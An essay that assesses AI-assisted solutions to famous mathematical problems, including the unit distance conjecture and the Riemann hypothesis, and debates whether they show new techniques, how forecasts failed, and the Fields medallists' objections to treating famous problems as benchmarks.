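| Trust required | In the "open" label and the checking method | In the keeper's secrecy, answer key and agreements with developers | In contributors and organisers until publication, and in the referees' judgement |

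## What a solved problem shows about the system that solved it

Some AI results withstand every objection raised so far, because the problem was open, strong mathematicians had worked on it for decades, and the solution is correct. Two examples are OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. What these results show about the systems depends on who supplied which ideas, and on whether the same ability is useful for anything besides answering questions posed by others.

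### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. On a large grid, a typical point has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because going 3 steps one way and 4 the other also covers that distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns these into unit distances, which gives about 6n pairs instead of 2n. Other distances give even more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly with n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any exponent above 1, even 1.01, the number of pairs should stay below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved an upper limit of a constant times n^(4/3), which left a wide gap where a counterexample could exist.

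OpenAI's model disproved a famous, much-studied Erdős conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the solutions to this and two other such Erdős problems as a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research. OpenAI credited the disproof to its model, but without the full record of prompts, outsiders can't rule out that somebody pointed the model towards a promising field.

The field was class field theory, a branch of number theory that describes certain ways of enlarging number systems. Bloom writes in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that the counterexample has added deep results from this theory to the tools used in combinatorics. The theory was decades old, so the model's contribution was to apply it to a question about points in the plane.

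### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected frequency. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula predicts about 78,628. The hypothesis guarantees that the error at a million is less than about 550, and that this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a statement about the zeros of what is now called the Riemann zeta function. Arguably, no problem in mathematics has received more human effort. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, writes that whole areas of number theory and a great many careers had rested on the assumption that it was true.

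In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff told an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed, but that it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Even a share of 100% would not have been a proof, because a vanishing fraction of the zeros could still have been exceptions. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead any further towards a proof.

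Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how the work was divided. The argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's new proof of a related theorem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation by constructing a function that vanishes several times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeated roots separately. If each of N solutions is a root repeated m times, then N is at most d/m, so more repetition gives a tighter bound.

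Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated roots, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge says he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the analogous situation in the real problem. They then tried to imitate the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain about √X links long, which Alpöge thought would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and admits he has little command of some of the mathematics Claude used there.

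OpenAI's AI also contributed. The timeline Mowshowitz summarises runs for less than six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI's mass release included a result on Stepanov's method, to 16 November. Alpöge had been working with Claude for longer than that. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted these months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

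Between the failure in August and the success in November, Claude gained an expert partner and a useful new paper, and the model itself may have improved. The proof doesn't show how much each of these mattered. Anthropic could find out by giving the November model the October paper without Alpöge's help, but only if that model had not trained on the finished proof.

The proof's correctness is not in doubt. Alpöge released it only in Lean, as 17 million lines of code, and by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified both the statement and the proof. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

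Understanding it will take longer. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) called it the least digested of three AI-assisted results announced that day. After a very early look, Tao wrote that it seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program (conjectures that connect number theory to the study of symmetry) and on arithmetic geometry. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

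The first attempts at an explanation also relied on AI. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide written with Claude and two other AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but proves none of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems. It is about 76,000 lines long, about 220 times shorter than the original.

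### Known techniques or new ones

Bloom, Litt and Romik wrote their commentary for Epoch AI before the October and November results. Bloom was most interested in whether AI can invent a technique. He pictures mathematics as a spiky shape, because specialists have pushed a long way in some directions and left gaps between them. The gaps lie inside the shape's convex hull, the region that a sheet stretched tightly over the spikes would enclose. Bloom thinks AI has been very good at filling gaps by connecting distant results, but that all its progress up to then had used existing ideas, "often in creative and unexpected ways". He wanted to know whether it could also expand the hull.

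By that standard, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture filled a gap, because the model connected two existing subjects, class field theory and the geometry of points.

Litt is more doubtful that anyone can make this judgement at the time. He writes that when a model beats a record, one can only tell in retrospect whether it did something new or just scaled up existing ideas or computing power. Some of the benchmark's problems might even have solutions already implicit in the literature.

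The distinction between old and new techniques also favors people less than it seems to, because most human research recombines known methods too. The Erdős–Sós conjecture had been open since 1962, but GPT-6 Astra's short proof needs little more than counting and induction, which every specialist who had tried the problem knew how to use. Sixty years of failed attempts are good evidence that it was hard to find the one arrangement of these tools that works. Adamczewski and Bloom had expected solutions to their 68 conjectures to contain important new ideas, but allowed that some might be surprisingly simple.

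The distinction does matter for predicting what comes next. A system that can only fill gaps will slow down when the good gaps are gone, while one that can invent techniques will open up new problems as it solves old ones. To tell them apart, Bloom suggests asking whether a method solves other problems, and whether it changes how people understand an area or is a collection of tricks that works once. The random-chain method for problem 1196 passes the first test, since it also settled a second conjecture. But Bloom adds that a solution's importance can take years or decades to become clear.

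The Riemann proof should be the best evidence in this dispute, but so far it is hard to use. Alpöge describes some of its ideas as new, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to hearing its "new ideas" explained. It also draws on a huge body of existing theorems. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine the proof used most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Until someone independent isolates the new parts, nobody can say whether they are a technique in Bloom's sense or an extraordinarily large piece of gap-filling.

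### Forecasts that failed

Opinions about what AI can solve have changed more clearly. In May 2026, Castelvecchi reported that proof length was one of the main limits on AI mathematics, and that current models could manage three or four pages at most. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expected ten pages soon but said that a hundred was beyond current systems. OpenAI had released its 18-page disproof of the unit distance conjecture the day before the article appeared. By November, a written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, though most of that was presumably padding, given how much the Lean version has since shrunk.

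Romik correctly predicted at least one dramatic AI result within a year. He also expected any breakthrough proofs in that year to be fairly short and mostly to produce counterexamples or rare objects. The unit distance result fits that description reasonably well, but the Riemann proof is very long and establishes a statement about infinitely many zeros.

Forecasters were further off. A week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, they still expected one in 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't update their numbers often, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. After the announcement, bettors raised their estimate of the chance that someone will settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an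 overreaction.

Yudkowsky also argues that this result is harder to attribute to selection. With earlier successes, one could reasonably suspect that AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the one to watch. This is a strong argument, and it rules out the effect of choosing the problem afterwards. It doesn't show how many other famous problems Anthropic's models have tried and failed to solve, or how much of the credit belongs to Alpöge.

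### From solving problems to doing research

A solved conjecture is almost no evidence of whether a system can come up with questions worth answering, because someone like Erdős or Riemann had already asked the question. Litt says that generating interesting questions takes a lot of effort, and that even turning an existing one into a form that a program can check involves some interesting mathematics. Mark Sellke, who works at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi that choosing what to study is "more a judgement call" and that people would go on doing it for a while. In the Riemann case, Alpöge, who found the simplified setting and recognised which real situation resembled it, seems to have supplied much of this judgement.

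Litt found it puzzling in May that AI systems weren't already making big discoveries, since they know more mathematics than any person, reason well and never get tired. He said it was unclear whether human mathematicians have a "secret sauce" that makes them creative. Results since then have made the lack of big discoveries less puzzling, but they haven't identified a secret sauce or ruled one out.

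AI's ability seems to carry over to checking other people's proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models. The number of false alarms the models raised is unknown, and Castelvecchi had reported in May that language models both missed errors and flagged ones that weren't there.

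It is less clear how far the ability carries over to the rest of research. In his commentary for Epoch AI, Bloom cautions that even an AI that solved every problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems would not necessarily be superhuman in every aspect of research. He writes that finding concrete constructions for well-defined questions is only one important part of mathematics. The Riemann proof is much more than a construction, but it also answers a question that somebody had already defined precisely.

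Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That seems about right. A proof found with Lean's help is decent evidence that a system will do well at other work that can be checked reliably, such as speeding up factoring software. It is much weaker evidence that the system will do well at work that depends on judging what matters, where no program can reject a bad answer.

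### What the Fields medallists objected to

OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They said this harms mathematics because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

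Tao, one of the signatories, had used the same problem, Navier–Stokes, to explain the harm a few days before OpenAI's announcement. The question is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In his posts of 3 September, he pointed out that the answer would hardly change weather forecasting, since engineers and scientists already know from experience how well their simulations work. Most of the value was in the new methods needed to find it. A mostly AI-generated solution could therefore use up the problem and leave the field with few new methods, or, as Tao put it, contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances".

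An accompanying Lean proof doesn't necessarily verify the written one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof OpenAI supplied for its Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. Someone who studies the written proof to learn its ideas is therefore reading an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede take the objection further. In *After Math* (2026), they had asked whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as many say it has solved chess and Go. After Alpöge's announcement, they argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. On this definition, the 17 million lines of Lean are not yet a proof.

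That objection goes too far. As Yates points out, mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". All of those became unconditional theorems in November, whether or not anyone understood the new argument. The medallists' version of the objection is harder to dismiss, but it applies much more strongly to Navier–Stokes, where few people needed the bare answer, than to the Riemann hypothesis, which so much other mathematics already relied on.

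A first proof can also be the start of understanding. The Lean proof shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a human-readable proof, written with heavy AI assistance, on the same day as the Riemann announcement, showing that the equations for a fluid without friction can break down. In his congress lecture, which McBurnett quotes, Tao argued for giving less credit to whoever proves a theorem first and more to those who digest it, until a result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI systems could do some of that work, although a shorter Lean file is still far from an explanation.

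Mathematicians and AI evaluators want different things from the same problems. A famous conjecture is valuable to evaluators because generations of experts have tried to solve it and it was widely recognized as a challenge before an AI attempted it. Mathematicians had hoped to learn the most from these same conjectures, and each can have only one first solution.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that students at the California Institute of Technology planned a 40-hour event in which 100 teams would use AI on open problems, with $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic. About 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it. After the two sides talked, the organisers changed the task to finding new proofs of old results. One organiser began listing long proofs that are hard to understand, including one of more than 250 pages that fills an entire 1963 issue of a journal.

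Such a test would come closer to measuring what the medallists care about. It would also bring back the difficulty that open problems were meant to avoid, since the old proofs are in every model's training data and only a person can decide whether a new proof is easier to understand.
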